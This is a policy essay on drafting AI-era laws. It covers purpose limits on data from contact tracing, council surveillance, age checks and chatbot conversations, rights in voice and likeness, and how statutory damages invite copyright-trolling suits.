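Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Users' phones, and later small tokens, recorded nearby devices. MIT Technology Review's *Singapore’s police now have access to contact tracing data* reports that the privacy policy promised to use the data "solely for the purpose of contact tracing". The minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave the same assurance in June 2020.

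In January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021) replied for the home affairs ministry, in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, that the Criminal Procedure Code lets the police obtain any data for an investigation. The next day, Balakrishnan said he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance (Mothership, 2021). That assurance had never bound the police, because a privacy policy cannot override a statute.

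The law minister, K. Shanmugam, defended police access to the contact-tracing data by asking how a murder victim's family would react if detectives ignored it. He said the police would use the data only for very serious offences, but conceded that no legislation required this (Singh, 2021, *Clarification by Minister for Foreign Affairs (TraceTogether)*). Three days later the government admitted its error and promised a law, but maintained that denying the police any access was against the public interest (Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, 2021, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*).

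Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), passed in February, restricts officials to using the data for contact tracing and bars the police from using it except for seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The limit applies "despite any other written law", which closes the gap that Balakrishnan had overlooked. Anyone who receives an improper demand for the data may refuse it, and an officer who misuses the data risks a fine of S$20,000 and two years in prison. Ministers cannot lengthen the list of offences by regulation.

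The law also permitted some uses of the data that the government had promised would not happen. Australia had barred its police from using any similar data in 2020. When opposition members raised that model, Tan replied that every country is different. Other members wanted the list to include molestation and offences against vulnerable people. Tan agreed that the data would help solve such crimes but refused to add them. If ministers could have changed the list on their own, it might soon have grown beyond seven entries.

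Singapore's police had asked for data from the TraceTogether contact-tracing programme only once, for a murder in May 2020, and learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app, according to Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*. By the end of April 2021, only 1,155 of the programme's 4.9 million users had asked to leave, according to Balakrishnan (2021), in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*. The low number is weak evidence of public trust, because the government had made participation mandatory shortly before disclosing that police could use the data.

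### The Poole school case

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) lets English councils watch people covertly to prevent or detect crime or disorder, if this is necessary and proportionate. Until 2012 a senior council official decided whether a case met that test.

In early 2008 two callers told Poole Borough Council that Jenny Paton had used a false address to get her youngest child into a popular school. The family owned one home inside the catchment area and one outside it. The council's head of legal services approved surveillance the same day a colleague asked for it. For three weeks an education officer drove past both homes, and once he followed Paton's car to a school with children in the car. He concluded that the family lived outside the catchment area, but the council decided that they had lived inside it on the relevant date and gave the child a place.

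In *Paton v Poole Borough Council* (2010), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found the surveillance unlawful. The council argued that giving a false address might be fraud, but it had never prosecuted a parent for it or threatened to. The tribunal decided that the real purpose was to police school admissions. Nobody had considered whether it was necessary to watch three children, who were aged between 3 and 10 and not suspected of anything. The deadline for proving residence had passed a month before the surveillance began.

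RIPA therefore already had a purpose limitation, which the council broke when it decided for itself whether its surveillance complied. But RIPA is a poor example of a law that made surveillance possible. The Home Office's *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* (2012), a guide for councils, explains that RIPA regulates covert techniques without granting any power to use them. Without RIPA, Poole might still have followed the family, who would then have had no tribunal to complain to.

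From November 2012, Parliament required councils to get a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance, and limited its use to offences that can carry six months or more in prison or that involve selling alcohol or tobacco to children. This ruled out surveillance for littering and dog fouling. It would not clearly have ruled out the Poole case, since fraud can carry ten years, so protection in a case like that depends on the magistrate.

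In 2013-14 magistrates rejected 26 of 517 applications, about 5%, according to the Chief Surveillance Commissioner (2014). His inspectors found that magistrates' knowledge of the law varied widely. One had approved surveillance retrospectively, and another had signed a notice containing the details of a different case. One borough went from 47 authorisations in the years before the change to none in the 16 months after it. The need to convince an outsider may have deterred weak applications, but the figures cannot prove it, because council surveillance was already declining, budgets were shrinking, and a national department was taking over benefit fraud investigations.

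Trading standards chiefs had questioned the need for magistrates' approval and hoped it would end what they called the "RIPA witch hunt", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Councils to need approval from magistrates for surveillance from 1 November*. Their concern about enforcement was reasonable, since by 2017 the new national regulator, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), was worried that the public might soon complain that authorities used covert surveillance too little.

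### Europol's request

The proposed EU Centre on child sexual abuse would receive reports from companies that scan for abuse images. In 2022, just after the European Commission proposed the centre, Europol officials met a senior Commission official. The minutes, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, read, "All data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement." Balkan Insight published the story of the meeting in 2023. Europol had asked for unfiltered data and wanted to use the scanning technology for other crimes, according to Techdirt's *Europol Tells EU Commission*.

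The centre does not exist yet, so nothing has been repurposed. The minutes record a wish that the provisional text of the EU regulation does not grant. But Europol had already reused data in another case. It mainly passed on millions of messages that police had taken from criminals' encrypted phone networks, including EncroChat. Computer Weekly reports that Europol kept copies and set out to build seven machine-learning models from the EncroChat messages. The EU's data protection supervisor intervened, and Europol never used the models. Its legal mandate did not cover such work at the time, but an expanded mandate in June 2022 did.

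Europol also has a serious argument for receiving the reports. When the EU's interim scanning law was about to lapse in March 2026, Europol's director stressed how much investigators rely on them (Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*). But many of the reports concern people who have committed no crime. Germany's federal police told Computer Weekly that 48.3% of the reports they received in 2024 (99,375 of 205,728) were not relevant under criminal law. Unfiltered access would have put many such people into a European police database.

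### How age checks work

AI laws for children create a similar store of data when they require companies to know who is a child. Companies have four main ways of finding out:

| Method | How it works | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | The user photographs a passport or licence, often with a selfie to match | Name, birth date, document number, address and face |
| Face estimation | Software guesses an age from a selfie | The image, unless the phone does the work or the company deletes it |
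| Operating-system signal | The phone passes on an age range that someone entered when setting it up | An age range, visible to every app that receives it |
| Age prediction | The service guesses from what the user writes and when | A label, drawn from conversations the user had for other reasons |

Checking identity documents is the most accurate method but collects the most personal data. Estimating age from a face need not identify anyone, but the US standards institute NIST found in 2024 that even the best software was wrong by about three years on average. Services therefore often turn away adults who look young and ask them for a document. If a service with 10 million adult users wrongly turns away 5% of them, 500,000 people have to prove their age another way. An age signal from the phone's operating system collects the least data, but a child can lie when setting up the phone. Predicting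 age from private conversations needs no new data, but it is itself a reuse of those conversations.

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had reached a customer-service contractor's systems and might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the images to review appeals from people whose age was in dispute. A bill that regulates only the first age check would not cover images collected for appeals.

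### What US rules require for chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing social relationship. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

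SB 243's extra duties depend on what the operator knows, so the law does not require anyone to collect identity documents, but operators can avoid those duties by not learning users' ages. From January 2027, another California law, AB 1043, narrows this loophole by making operating systems send apps an age range and by treating an app that receives it as knowing the user's age. Developers may not pass the signal on for unrelated purposes. New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, instead requires regular reminders for users of every age, so operators do not need to find out who is a child.

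From July 2027, SB 243 also requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports may not contain personal information, so the state can see whether operators are making referrals without receiving data that another agency could use against a user.

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a service collects data from children under 13. This discouraged age checks, because a company might break the law by collecting the data that showed a user was a child. In February 2026 the FTC said it would not pursue companies that collect data to check age, provided they use it for nothing else and delete it promptly. This limit on use is sensible, but the FTC can withdraw an enforcement policy more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

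The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would go much further. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age with more than a typed birth date. Its supporters can point to teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots, and to how easily users can lie about their age. But every adult would have to pass a check, often run by an outside firm with a stake in the rule.

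### Reporting dangerous conversations

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its systems had detected "gun violence activity and planning", and safety staff recommended telling the Canadian authorities, according to the newsletter AI Governance Lead (2026). The company decided that the conversations did not show an imminent threat and did not tell the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people, most of them at the local school.

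No law had clearly required a report. Canada's privacy statute allows, but does not require, a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, and US law has a similar permission. US providers must report child abuse images they find, but they do not have to search for them, partly because courts might treat a legally required search as a government search that needs a warrant.

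In August 2025, OpenAI said that human reviewers could refer imminent threats against others to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it told the Canadian government that it had loosened its referral criteria, would now report the same account, and had set up a direct contact with the national police. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the company never delivered its promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

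The province and the local school board filed that suit in California in September. It relies on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026).

The case for a duty to report is strong. OpenAI's staff had read the messages and some of them were alarmed, while the people in danger knew nothing. Since the *Tarasoff* case in 1976, California has required therapists to protect people their patients threaten. The local police had been to the shooter's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it, so a report would have reached officers who could connect it with what they knew. But that earlier contact had not led the police to prevent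 the attack, which weakens this argument.

Attackers are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones, as they do with image classifiers. If 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest will flag about 10,000 innocent people, such as novelists, angry teenagers and people in despair. Human reviewers can remove many of these, but a company liable only for failing to report will report the doubtful cases. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who expect one may stop confiding in anybody.

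Requests made after a crime are different. OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026) and is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). Insisting on proper legal process protects users in general, but a request for one dead suspect's messages affects few other people, and the families have good reason to want them.

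### Which safeguards worked

*No retention* is the most reliable limit, because nobody can reuse, steal or demand a record that no longer exists. Singapore's contact-tracing devices erased their data after 25 days, and by February 2024 officials had also deleted the central records, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), a notice from the digital ministry. The exception is data from the 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. Texas sets penalties of up to $10,000 each time a pornography site or its contractor keeps identifying information from an age check. Deletion can hurt victims, however, because parents who sue a chatbot company need proof of what it knew about their child's age. A bill can require the company to keep the result, date and method of each check but delete the document and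 the selfie. The deletion rule should also cover material submitted in appeals or held by contractors.

*Purpose limitation* failed in Singapore when it was only a promise, and in Poole when the council applied the rule to itself. Singapore's statute seems to have worked better. The only criminal case for which officials kept data in 2024 predates the statute, which suggests that the police rarely or never used its new exceptions in court. Drafters should copy the words "despite any other written law", because an AI bill that only forbids the company to reuse data does not limit police powers or court orders.

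Excluding evidence gathered outside a law's purpose removes much of the incentive to look for it. In Singapore, prosecutors may not use tracing data to prove a lesser offence in a separate trial. Tan admitted that prosecutors could not keep the data apart if one trial covered both a serious and a lesser offence. English guidance leaves the courts to decide whether to exclude such evidence. Exclusion could keep police from acting when a flagged conversation reveals a different victim, so a reporting law needs a short list of grave crimes for which they may still use the material.

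*Separate custody* means keeping data with a body other than the one that wants it. Singapore's health and digital offices held the tracing data until it was deleted, and the law forbade them to give it to the police for offences outside the list. The EU Centre would be a similar buffer against Europol, but nobody has tested it yet.

Judging only by the rejection rate, warrants did less in England than their reputation suggests, and the commissioner blamed a lack of training. They suit requests for one person's records, such as the Tumbler Ridge chats. A company that reports an imminent attack cannot wait for a warrant, so a judge should later review what the police keep.

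*Published access figures* are needed to tell whether the other safeguards work, though they don't prevent misuse themselves. England's figures show that councils authorised covert surveillance 309 times in 2018 and 206 times in 2024 (IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*). Singapore's single police request became public only because members of parliament asked about it. A law on dangerous conversations should require companies to publish how many they refer to the police, and the police to publish how many of those led to action. If fewer than one in a hundred did, legislators would have grounds to raise the threshold for referral.

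## Creating rights in a person's voice and likeness

Legislators can let people stop others from copying their faces and voices, which AI tools can now do from a few photographs or a short recording. The main drafting choice is whether to write this as a personal protection or a property right.

A personal protection lets someone object when others use her face or voice without her consent. She can permit a particular use, but she cannot sell the protection, and normally only she can sue. She can sell a property right, license it exclusively or leave it to her heirs, and whoever holds it can sue. Suppose a singer signs a contract with an advertising firm and later regrets it. If her right is personal, the firm may be able to sue her for breaking the contract, but it never owns her voice. If she has sold a property right, the firm can stop her from licensing a clone of herself to anyone else.

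### From privacy to publicity

American law began with the personal kind of right. In 1900 Abigail Roberson found her portrait on 25,000 flour advertisements and sued, according to testimony to a congressional subcommittee by Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania (*Statement of Jennifer E. Rothman*, 2024). New York's highest court rejected her claim, and in 1903 the state banned the use of a living person's name or picture in advertising or trade without written consent. Courts and legislatures elsewhere followed. Rothman stresses that these early laws protected performers and politicians as well as private people.

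The saleable version of the right came out of *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), a Second Circuit case about baseball players' pictures. Haelan sold chewing gum and had contracts for the exclusive use of players' photographs. Its rival Topps used photographs of the same players. Topps argued that New York's privacy right was personal, so the players had only promised not to sue Haelan, and Haelan had no right it could enforce against anyone else.

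Existing law already let Haelan sue Topps for persuading players to break their contracts. But another company had obtained some of the players' contracts and passed them on to Topps, and Haelan's existing claim did not cover those. The majority therefore recognised a separate "right of publicity", which a player could grant exclusively to one company. Judge Jerome Frank reasoned, plausibly, that actors and ball-players like being in advertisements but would earn little from them without exclusive deals. However, no player was a party to the case, and the new right immediately benefited Haelan, a gum company.

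Other judges struggled with it, and in 1956 a federal appeals court compared the state of the law to "a haystack in a hurricane" (Moldawer, 2025).

### Elvis Presley and the rights of the dead

A personal protection usually ends when the person dies, so heirs have a strong reason to want the right treated as property. Elvis Presley had given the merchandising rights in his name and image to a company controlled by his manager, Colonel Tom Parker. Two days after Presley died in August 1977, that company licensed them to a poster seller. A Memphis charity then offered donors small pewter copies of a statue of Presley it hoped to build, and the poster company tried to stop the giveaway. In 1980 the Sixth Circuit sided with the charity, holding that under Tennessee law the right ended when Presley died.

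Tennessee's legislature reversed that result with the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984, which made everyone's name and likeness a "freely assignable and licensable" property right. The right lasts for ten years after death and then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially, so it may never expire. Presley's estate, which had opened Graceland to paying visitors two years earlier, had much to gain.

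Other states followed, and people who managed or inherited famous names were prominent among the campaigners:

- Indiana protects a personality for 100 years after death, including gestures and mannerisms. CMG Worldwide, an Indianapolis agency that licenses dead celebrities, campaigned for the 1994 law. In 2011 a federal judge ruled that it did not cover people who had died before it passed, and rejected a claim over guns named after the bank robber John Dillinger in two video games. Legislators extended the law to the earlier dead the next year.
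- California set a term of 50 years in 1984 and raised it to 70 in 1999, after lobbying by Fred Astaire's widow, Robyn. She had earlier licensed footage of him for commercials in which he appeared to dance with a vacuum cleaner.
- New York added a 40-year right in 2020, with support from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA.

Marilyn Monroe's estate, a CMG client, lost under these laws. In 2007 two federal judges held that she could not have left anyone a right that did not exist when she died in 1962. California amended its law that year to remove this obstacle. But her executors had told the tax authorities that she lived in New York, which then recognized no such right after death. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held the estate to that position, so the families of photographers who had taken her picture could keep selling the photographs.

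Rights that last long after a performer's death look like rent-seeking, because they can't encourage the performer to make new work after death. Supporters answer that performers value being able to provide for their families, and that relatives need a way to stop fakes. In 2025 Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked strangers to stop sending her AI videos of him. Her complaint supports letting relatives object for some years after a death, but that doesn't require a right that a licensing agency can hold for a century.

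### How far plaintiffs have stretched the right

The repurposing test is awkward to apply here because the right has two original aims. The 1903 law protected people from unwanted exposure, while *Haelan* protected the value of exclusive deals. A suit can serve one aim while having little to do with the other.

Samsung ran an advertisement in which a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown stood beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, the show's hostess, sued. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but that the advertisement could still violate the state's judge-made right because it evoked her identity. A jury awarded her $403,000. Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting when the court refused to rehear the case, warned that a right to stop anyone from reminding the public of a celebrity would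 take too much from everybody else. The use was commercial, as in 1903, because Samsung was selling video recorders. But the court had extended protection from a person's likeness to her identity, which the statute's narrower wording did not allow.

Companies that buy publicity rights can also use them against artists. Gary Saderup drew the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the picture on T-shirts. Comedy III, which owned the dead comedians' rights, sued him and won $75,000 in profits and $150,000 in legal fees. California's Supreme Court upheld the award in 2001, but said an artist would not be liable if he transformed the likeness into something more than an imitation. Judges have since disagreed about what counts as transforming a likeness, in cases Zhang (2025) describes on video games, T-shirts, rap songs and film titles.

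In *de Havilland v. FX* (2018), a California appeals court refused to extend the right to a television drama. Olivia de Havilland had objected to her portrayal in the series *Feud*. The trial judge let her case go ahead, partly because the makers had tried to make the portrayal realistic. The appeals court recognized that this reasoning would threaten any accurate film about a real person, and held that nobody, however famous, owns history. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. FX could afford the lawsuit, but a small producer might have cut the scenes.

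Ordinary people in Illinois have sued companies that trade in personal data under a state law, in force since 1999, that bars the commercial use of anyone's identity without written consent. The law's fixed damages make class actions worthwhile. Whitepages showed visitors a free preview of Stephanie Lukis's details, then offered them a subscription to reports on anybody. In 2020 a federal judge let her suit proceed because the preview used her details to advertise reports on other people.

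Courts have rejected other Illinois claims. A photo agency could display a woman's picture on its website because the picture was what it was selling. A magazine publisher could sell lists of its subscribers because it had not used their names to attract buyers. A man who found his 1995 school yearbook photograph in advertising for the genealogy site Ancestry lost in 2024 because he had missed the one-year deadline to sue.

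The suits against people-search sites are a new use of these rights, but they are hard to call an abuse. They are closer to Roberson's complaint about the flour advertisements than *Haelan* is. A legislature should state whether a law on AI replicas covers data brokers.

### Rothman's argument against a saleable right

Rothman told Congress in 2024 that a federal right in a person's voice and likeness should not be transferable to anyone else. "No one should own another person," she said, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* She objected that the bills then circulating would let a company control someone's voice and likeness permanently and in any context. A law passed to protect singers from fakes could then let a company fake a singer against her wishes.

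Performers do sign such deals, as Presley did with his manager, and so do unknown people with little bargaining power. Mundy (2026) reports that contestants on *America's Got Talent* give up their publicity rights permanently, including for media that do not exist yet. Performers can also lose publicity claims to whoever owns the copyright in a recording. Rothman cites actors filmed for the arcade game *Mortal Kombat*, whose performances reappeared in home versions. A court held that federal copyright law overrode their publicity claims.

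An asset can also be transferred without its owner's agreement. After a civil jury found that O.J. Simpson had killed Fred Goldman's son, Goldman asked a California judge to give him Simpson's right of publicity towards the unpaid damages. The judge refused in 2006, but such requests are easier to argue under a statute that calls the right property. Tax authorities also treat the right as property. The IRS argued that Michael Jackson's image and likeness were worth $161 million when he died. Tax on that sum might have forced his heirs to license them heavily. In 2021, the Tax Court valued them at about $4 million.

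### The reply from unions and labels

Performers' unions and record labels answer that people who earn a living with their voices need something they can license. This was Judge Frank's position, and there is good evidence for it. Muhammad Ali received $50 million in 2006 for most of the rights in his name and likeness. He could hardly have raised that much from permissions he could revoke. The country singer Randy Travis, who lost most of his speech to a stroke, released a new song in 2024 with an AI version of his voice, made with his approval. Copyright would not have given a young singer the same control, because it protects her songs but not necessarily the sound of her voice, as Representative Hank Johnson pointed out in the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024).

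Labels add that they have the staff to find fakes and the money to sue. American drafters have another reason to treat voice and likeness as property. Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from suits over what users post, does not apply to intellectual property claims. In 2021 the Third Circuit let the newsreader Karen Hepp sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph, because it treated Pennsylvania's right of publicity as intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit applies the exception only to federal intellectual property. The NO FAKES bill of 2025 describes its subject as "intellectual property rights" in voice and likeness (Ginsburg and Austin, 2025, *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective*). Congress could expose platforms to suits just as well by writing an exception to section 230, without making anyone's voice saleable.

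The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Rothman objects to sale and open-ended control, while most of the unions' examples need only a licence for a described use. SAG-AFTRA's contract after the 2023 strike requires studios to get consent for a replica and describe its intended use. California and New York have since passed similar rules for individual contracts. Under these rules, a clause letting a replica do work the performer would have done in person is unenforceable if it does not describe the uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. Ali's sale is the hard case for Rothman, since a ban on selling would have cost Ali money he wanted.

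The old personal protection has also worked better against AI than its critics might expect. Two voice actors alleged that the company Lovo cloned their voices from recordings they had made for what they thought were limited purposes. In 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims but let the state claims continue, including one under the law passed after Roberson's defeat. The lack of a federal right still matters, the National Law Review observes, because people in states with weaker laws may have no such claim.

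### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee chose property again in 2024. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, which both houses passed unanimously and the governor signed that March, amended the 1984 law in four main ways:

1. It added voice, defined as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the real voice or a simulation.
2. It made anyone liable who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person has not authorised it.
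3. It made suppliers liable for software or services whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's likeness or voice without authorisation.
4. It let record companies sue. A company with an exclusive recording contract, or an exclusive licence to distribute an artist's recordings, may enforce the artist's rights.

Supporters had a real gap to close, because the 1984 law did not mention voices and was limited to uses such as advertising, merchandise and fundraising. But the second change has no such limit, so the offence no longer requires a link to commercial use. The definition of voice also does not mention AI, so a literal reading could cover a human impressionist who posts a recording.

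The main protection for such people is a list of exemptions for news, criticism, satire, parody and portrayals of real people in films. The list applies only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use, so it gives a defendant nothing beyond the constitutional defence she already had, and she may need a full lawsuit to find out whether she qualifies. The film exemption is better drafted because it is lost only if the work is intended to create, and does create, the false impression of an authentic recording in which the person took part.

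Giving record companies standing to sue helps artists who cannot afford a lawyer. It also allows a label to sue fans over a cloned chorus that the singer does not mind, since the Act does not require the label to ask her or share what it recovers. She could authorise the fans herself, unless her contract forbids it. If her own label makes the clone, she must sue the company that controls her releases.

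### Denmark's bill

Denmark plans to add its protection to copyright law, and the government's text combines both models. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced a bill on October 8, 2026, after someone turned a picture of her into a video without her consent. She hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill still needed parliament's approval as of The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). The government had missed two earlier start dates, in March and July.

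The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) would forbid making available to the public, without consent, a realistic digital imitation of anyone's appearance, voice or movements. A separate section would protect performances by actors, musicians and other artists. Both protections would last for 50 years after the person's death.

The performers' right works much like copyright. Performers can transfer it and leave it to heirs, collecting societies can license it, and the copyright rules on platforms' liability apply. The protection for everyone else is closer to a personal right. The ministry kept it out of collective licensing because physical characteristics are so closely tied to personality. Consent must be specific and informed, and the publisher has to prove it. The person can withdraw consent for future uses, although contract law still governs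 any deal they signed. There is no fine, and a person who is imitated can claim compensation in the civil courts. But the ministry's main purpose was to make unauthorised imitations illegal content, so that EU rules would oblige platforms to act on reports.

"Realistic" means likely to be confused with the real person. The ban doesn't cover fantasy creatures or obvious drawings, and it usually won't cover clearly labelled imitations. The offence is narrower than Tennessee's.

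The exemption for satire is less secure. It covers caricature, parody and criticism of power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. One example in the notes is a fake police chief who calls for vigilante justice. But those interests include reputation, and the notes also mention damaging someone's public image by linking him to generally condemned acts, which satirists routinely do to politicians. The ministry says public figures must tolerate more and that obvious satire is safe, but a platform's moderators will make the first judgment, as they do under India's rules. An imitation can also lose the exemption even if its publisher did not know it could mislead.

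The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz considers the idea sound but calls copyright the wrong framework for it. In October 2025 a member of parliament asked the minister, in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), why a law against sharing belongs in a statute meant to encourage sharing through licences. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) defends the new right because it matches market reality, especially for performers, but argues that it should come with inalienable moral rights at least as strong as an author's. It also argues that personality law serves victims of sexual deepfakes better. That seems right, because a woman in a fake sexual video has no interest in licensing it.

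### Comparing the drafting choices

| Choice | Tennessee after the ELVIS Act | Denmark's 2025 draft | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person sell it? | Yes | Performers can transfer theirs, others can only consent | Not while alive |
| Limit on licences | None | No fixed length, but ordinary people can withdraw consent | Contract rule on replicas, no fixed length |
| Children | Parent or guardian decides | No special rule | Parent or guardian decides |
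| After death | 10 years, then while in commercial use | 50 years | 40 years |
| Who enforces it? | The person, heirs, buyers and record companies | The person in court, and anyone by reporting to a platform | The person, or the holder of a dead performer's right |
| Expressive works | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects them | Satire exempt unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | Mostly left to judges for the living |

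The safest rule forbids people from selling the rights to their voice and likeness during their lifetime but lets them license those rights. Some stars will earn less under this rule. As a compromise, a bill could permit exclusive licences lasting a few years. Haelan's contracts involved only licences of this kind.

A cap on licence length should apply only to making new replicas. If it covered finished works, a studio would have to withdraw a film when the licence ran out, which would make such films hard to finance. Each licence should describe the uses it permits, and sexual or political uses should need separate consent. Investors will pay somewhat less for a right that expires, and performers will bear part of that loss.

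A parent's consent is not enough to protect a child whose voice or likeness is licensed. In 1983 New York's highest court held that the actress Brooke Shields could not revoke the consent her mother had given for a photographer to use pictures taken when she was ten. A child's licence should end at 18 unless she renews it, and a court should approve any large deal made before then. Under this rule, producers of long-running series will have to negotiate again when a child actor turns 18.

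Rights in a person's voice and likeness that ended ten or twenty years after death would last through most close relatives' grief. A bill can separate the right to stop deceptive replicas from the right to sell souvenirs, and let the selling right lapse if nobody registers it. Heirs of stars who stay famous longer would lose income, but historians and film-makers would face fewer demands for payment.

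Record companies can help artists enforce these rights, but they should need the artist's written consent for each lawsuit, and she should receive a fixed share of the award. Requiring consent slows the response to a fake that is spreading quickly, though a label could still send a removal request immediately and get her consent before going to court.

*Expressive works.* The law should explicitly exempt biography, satire, news and fiction, even when the portrayal is realistic, unless the work is presented as an authentic recording. The exemption should not cover intimate images. Defendants also need an early ruling, with their legal costs paid if they win, because FX initially lost in court over a drama that the law protected. Under this rule, people would have to tolerate convincing but plainly fictional portrayals that they dislike.

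## Choosing who may sue and what they can win

Statutory damages are fixed awards that require no proof of loss. Without them, few people whose faces or voices are misused could afford to sue, because a contested lawsuit costs thousands of dollars. They also help when a company does a little harm to many people, none of whom would sue over a few dollars. But fixed awards also attract lawsuits from people who haven't been harmed. If the sum is large and violations are common, lawyers can make a living by finding violations and demanding settlements.

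### Why innocent defendants settle

A defendant who thinks only about money will accept any offer that satisfies

settlement < (chance of losing × award) + cost of defence.

Suppose a company wrongly accuses a man of downloading 30 of its films. The usual minimum award in US copyright law is $750 per work, so he would owe at least $22,500 if he lost. He puts the chance of losing at 5%, but a lawyer would cost $15,000. Fighting the case would therefore cost him at least 0.05 × $22,500 + $15,000 = $16,125 on average. If the company offers to drop the case for $5,000, paying would save him more than $11,000 on average.

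The award accounts for only $1,125 of that total. Even a defendant certain of winning would pay up to $15,000 to avoid litigating, so lowering the award barely helps him. He needs a cheap way to end the case early, or a rule that lets him recover his costs.

In a class action, by contrast, most of the company's expected cost comes from the possible award, so limiting the award helps a great deal. If 10,000 visitors to a website can each claim $5,000, a 5% chance of losing means an expected loss of $2.5 million before legal fees.

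Suing also has to be worthwhile for the plaintiff. A plaintiff who sends the same complaint to thousands of people spends little on each and can drop the few cases that defendants contest.

### Mass suits over downloaded films

Prenda Law, an American firm that sued thousands of people over pornographic films in the early 2010s, took this method furthest. Its lawyers acquired rights in films through companies they controlled, uploaded some of the films to file-sharing sites themselves, and then sued people who downloaded them. John Steele, one of the firm's leaders, pleaded guilty in 2017, according to Techdirt's *Prenda May Be Dead, But Copyright Trolling Still Going Strong* (2017). He was later sentenced to five years in prison, and his partner Paul Hansmeier to fourteen.

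The lawful version of the business is much larger. Matthew Sag, a law professor, calls it copyright trolling and describes settlements "priced below the cost of defense" on his website's *Copyright Trolling* page. The plaintiff usually knows only an internet address, so it sues a "John Doe" and asks the court to make the internet provider name the account holder. In 2013, suits against several John Does at once made up over 43% of US copyright filings, and three quarters of that year's claims concerned pornography, according to Copyright Evidence's *Sag (2015b)*, a summary of his study. By 2015, John Doe suits of all kinds had reached 58% of filings. Sag's *Copyright Trolling, An Empirical Study* (2015) blames statutory damages and the rules that let a plaintiff sue many unrelated people in one case. It adds that the model works particularly well for pornography, presumably because few people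 want to contest such an accusation in public.

Balganesh and Gelbach (2023) reply that a few unusual plaintiffs distort this picture. Sag's data support them on this point. The three busiest plaintiffs filed more than 93% of John Doe copyright suits in 2014, according to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Lawsuits Dominated By Just Three Movie Companies*. So statutory damages have not turned most copyright owners into trolls, but two or three companies were enough to account for half of federal copyright suits. A rule aimed at repeat filers would burden hardly anyone else.

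Nearly all of these suits now come from one company, Strike 3 Holdings, which owns about 2,000 adult films. TorrentFreak's *Lawsuits Continue to Put U.S. BitTorrent Pirates in a Financial Hurt Locker* (2025) reports that the company filed more than 3,900 suits in 2024. It filed about 4,090 in 2025 and has filed more than 20,000 since 2017. Two thirds of the 2025 suits had closed by the end of the year, typically after the defendant paid several thousand dollars, according to TorrentFreak's *Strike 3’s Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025*. WDEF's *Porn Company Files Thousands Of Lawsuits Against Its Own Viewers* summarises a Guardian analysis in which legal experts estimate that the company earns $20 million to $30 million a year from settlements.

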